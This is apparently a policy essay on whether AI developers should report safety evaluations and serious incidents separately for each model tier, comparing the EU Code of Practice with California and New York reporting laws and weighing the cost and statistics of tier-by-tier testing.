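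Developers seldom publish how much computation they used, so an outsider usually can't tell whether a model like Luna is above the threshold. Computation is also becoming a poorer guide to danger as small models improve. OpenAI rated Luna as High for biology and cybersecurity, regardless of how much computation its training used. California's legislators wrote that models behind the frontier might pose catastrophic risks in future, and told the state's technology department to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

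Neither state requires a report for each subscription plan. The transparency report must list "generally applicable" restrictions on use, which may not include a limit that applies only to free accounts.

### What incident reports must include

Under the EU Code, developers report a death within 10 days of learning that their model was involved, and serious harm to someone's physical or mental health within 15. They report serious disruption to critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. A death after long conversations with a chatbot could therefore be reportable if the developer had reason to suspect that the model contributed.

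According to draft guidelines from the European Commission (2025), the AI Act requires reports only of "serious incidents". A fallback model could give thousands of poor answers without triggering a report if none of them led to serious harm.

The American thresholds are much higher. California and New York require reports of "critical safety incidents", which include harm from a catastrophic risk and deaths or injuries caused by a loss of control over the model. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A single suicide after conversations with ChatGPT would not normally qualify. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York.

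| Detail | EU Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Probably: the report must identify the model, which can mean a particular version | Not requested |
| Subscription plan | Not requested | Not requested |
| Safeguards in force | In part: the analysis must cover safeguards that failed or that someone got round | Not requested |

California and New York both require incident reports to give the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. A company could put the version and plan in the description, but it doesn't have to. Both states keep individual reports out of public records. California will publish anonymised totals from 2027 and New York from 2028, so researchers will probably not be able to compare tiers.

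The European report contains more, but its first version need not include the analysis of causes, which covers the prompts, the model's replies and any failed safeguards. The developer adds this in updates every four weeks, or in a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Samwald and colleagues warn that information about an incident can be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" even before the company hears of it, so they ask developers to keep records in advance. A log of which model wrote each reply would serve this purpose well, although the Code doesn't specifically require one.

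*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons from nine safety-critical industries, but it concentrates on how institutions should divide the work and leaves out operational details, such as what information a report form should require. Even required information may not become public. Under NHTSA's crash order, carmakers must give the system's version but can ask the agency to keep it secret.

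### Arguments for reporting by tier

Free users may be poorer, as the JAMA Psychiatry researchers noted about people at risk of psychosis, while paying users are more likely to use AI at work. The two groups ask different questions, so a model that is adequate for one may be a poor choice for the other. A developer that reports one figure for the whole product can't show whether the people most at risk are getting the weakest protection.

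An average can also hide a bad tier that handles little of the traffic. Suppose a fallback model writes 5% of a chatbot's replies and gives a harmful answer to 10% of risky prompts, while the main model does so for 1%. The overall rate is 1.45%. If the company halves the main model's rate, the overall rate falls by about a third, to 0.975%, even though the fallback model still gives harmful answers to 10% of risky prompts.

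Regulators and outside researchers who don't know which tier produced a harmful reply might press for the wrong remedy. Retraining the large model won't help if the reply came from a small one, and replacing the small model won't help if the cause was an instruction that OpenAI gives to every model. OpenAI can often find the source of the problem in its logs, but outsiders depend on what the company records and releases.

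### Arguments against

Testing every configuration would be expensive. Three models, four reasoning settings and separate protections for adults and teenagers already make 24 configurations, not counting routers, fallbacks or new builds. Repeating OpenAI's costly search for jailbreaks on each one would be a poor use of a safety budget. But the expense is mostly a reason to limit the hardest tests, since sending a fixed set of prompts to each model and grading the replies automatically costs far less.

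Small samples are a more serious difficulty. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

prompts per tier. Telling 10% from 20% takes about 200 prompts, but telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300. With 20 tests and four tiers compared to the flagship, there would be 80 comparisons, and about four would look significant by chance even if all the tiers were the same.

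Developers can add prompts to a test to get better statistics, but they have to work with however many deaths and injuries occur. Suppose a company records 15 serious incidents in a year, two of them among subscribers, who make up one in 18 of its users. Subscribers would seem to be 2.6 times as likely to be harmed as free users. But even if everyone faced the same risk, two or more of the 15 incidents would involve subscribers about one time in five by chance. Subscribers probably also send more messages, which would make a comparison by user misleading even with a larger sample.

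Variants change quickly as well. The health gap between free and paid ChatGPT changed at least twice in two months, and a report that took three months to prepare would have missed this. Developers can partly address the problem by listing the build and test date beside each result, though they can't promise that the result will still apply when someone reads it.

Publishing some details could help attackers. For example, a table of jailbreak resistance by tier shows them which model to try first. OpenAI evidently thought this risk acceptable when it published Luna's scores, but details of particular filters would help an attacker more than an overall percentage. The EU Code and the California and New York laws let developers remove sensitive material before publication. The two state laws also require developers to describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can.

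Few customers will read the tables, and those who do may not know which row applies to them. In the Ipsos survey, many people with paid access were unsure which plan they had. A model name beside each answer would help customers more. The tables are useful mainly to doctors, journalists, regulators and researchers, who can turn them into advice. For example, a doctor might tell patients to use a free chatbot for general questions but check its answers about medicines with a pharmacist. The doctor would need results for the free model to know whether that was good advice.

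### Three ways to report

| Option | Who has proposed it | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full report for every tier | Nobody in this form; constructed here for comparison | Leaves the fewest gaps | Repeats expensive tests for little gain |
| The strongest setting for dangerous capability, the weakest for behaviour | Constructed here from OpenAI's testing practice | Gives two limits at low cost | The weakest model may not behave worst |
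| Results from another model, with a stated justification | The EU Code, for models "similarly safe or safer" | Saves tests while letting others check the reasoning | Works badly for behaviour, and the justification may stay private |

Others have asked for parts of the first option. For example, the researchers who objected to the missing tests of GPT-5.4 Pro wanted separate results for that system, but not for every plan and setting. Reports for every tier would have included those results, but they would also have required biology tests on settings with almost no chance of changing a model's risk rating.

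The second option extends OpenAI's current practice of running capability tests at maximum reasoning effort and behavioural tests at the minimum. The capability half is sound if the developer also checks how easily people can misuse the weaker models. The behavioural half fails because nobody knows in advance which model will behave worst. If OpenAI had tested only Luna in July, it would have found the worst result for protecting users' files but missed the worst result for self-harm, which was Sol's. OpenAI could test every model and publish only the lowest score on each measure, but that would take most of the work of a full behavioural report.

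For the third option, the quality of the justification matters most. Miles Brundage wanted OpenAI to give one for o3-pro. The EU's conditions are a good template because they require evidence about safeguards and tendencies as well as ability. But outsiders can check the justification only if the company publishes it, which the Code doesn't require.

A combination of the three would probably work better than any one alone. Developers could publish behavioural results for every model available to customers, at the default and highest settings, and name the plans that use the highest setting. For dangerous capabilities, they could rely on tests of the strongest model and publish a short justification for each model they did not test. They would test a weaker model or a "Pro" setting separately when it might cross a threshold, or when its safeguards were clearly worse than those of the model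 tested in its place. OpenAI already does much of this, so the extra work should be modest. The largest addition would be tests of fallbacks, where one model takes over a conversation that another began.

A company should log the technical details of every conversation, even if there are too few incidents to compare tiers, because it can't reliably reconstruct them a year later. A regulator investigating a single death could use those details to find out which model wrote the replies and whether a safeguard failed. Published incident counts are useful only if they come with each tier's exposure, such as the number of messages its users sent, and a warning when the numbers are small.
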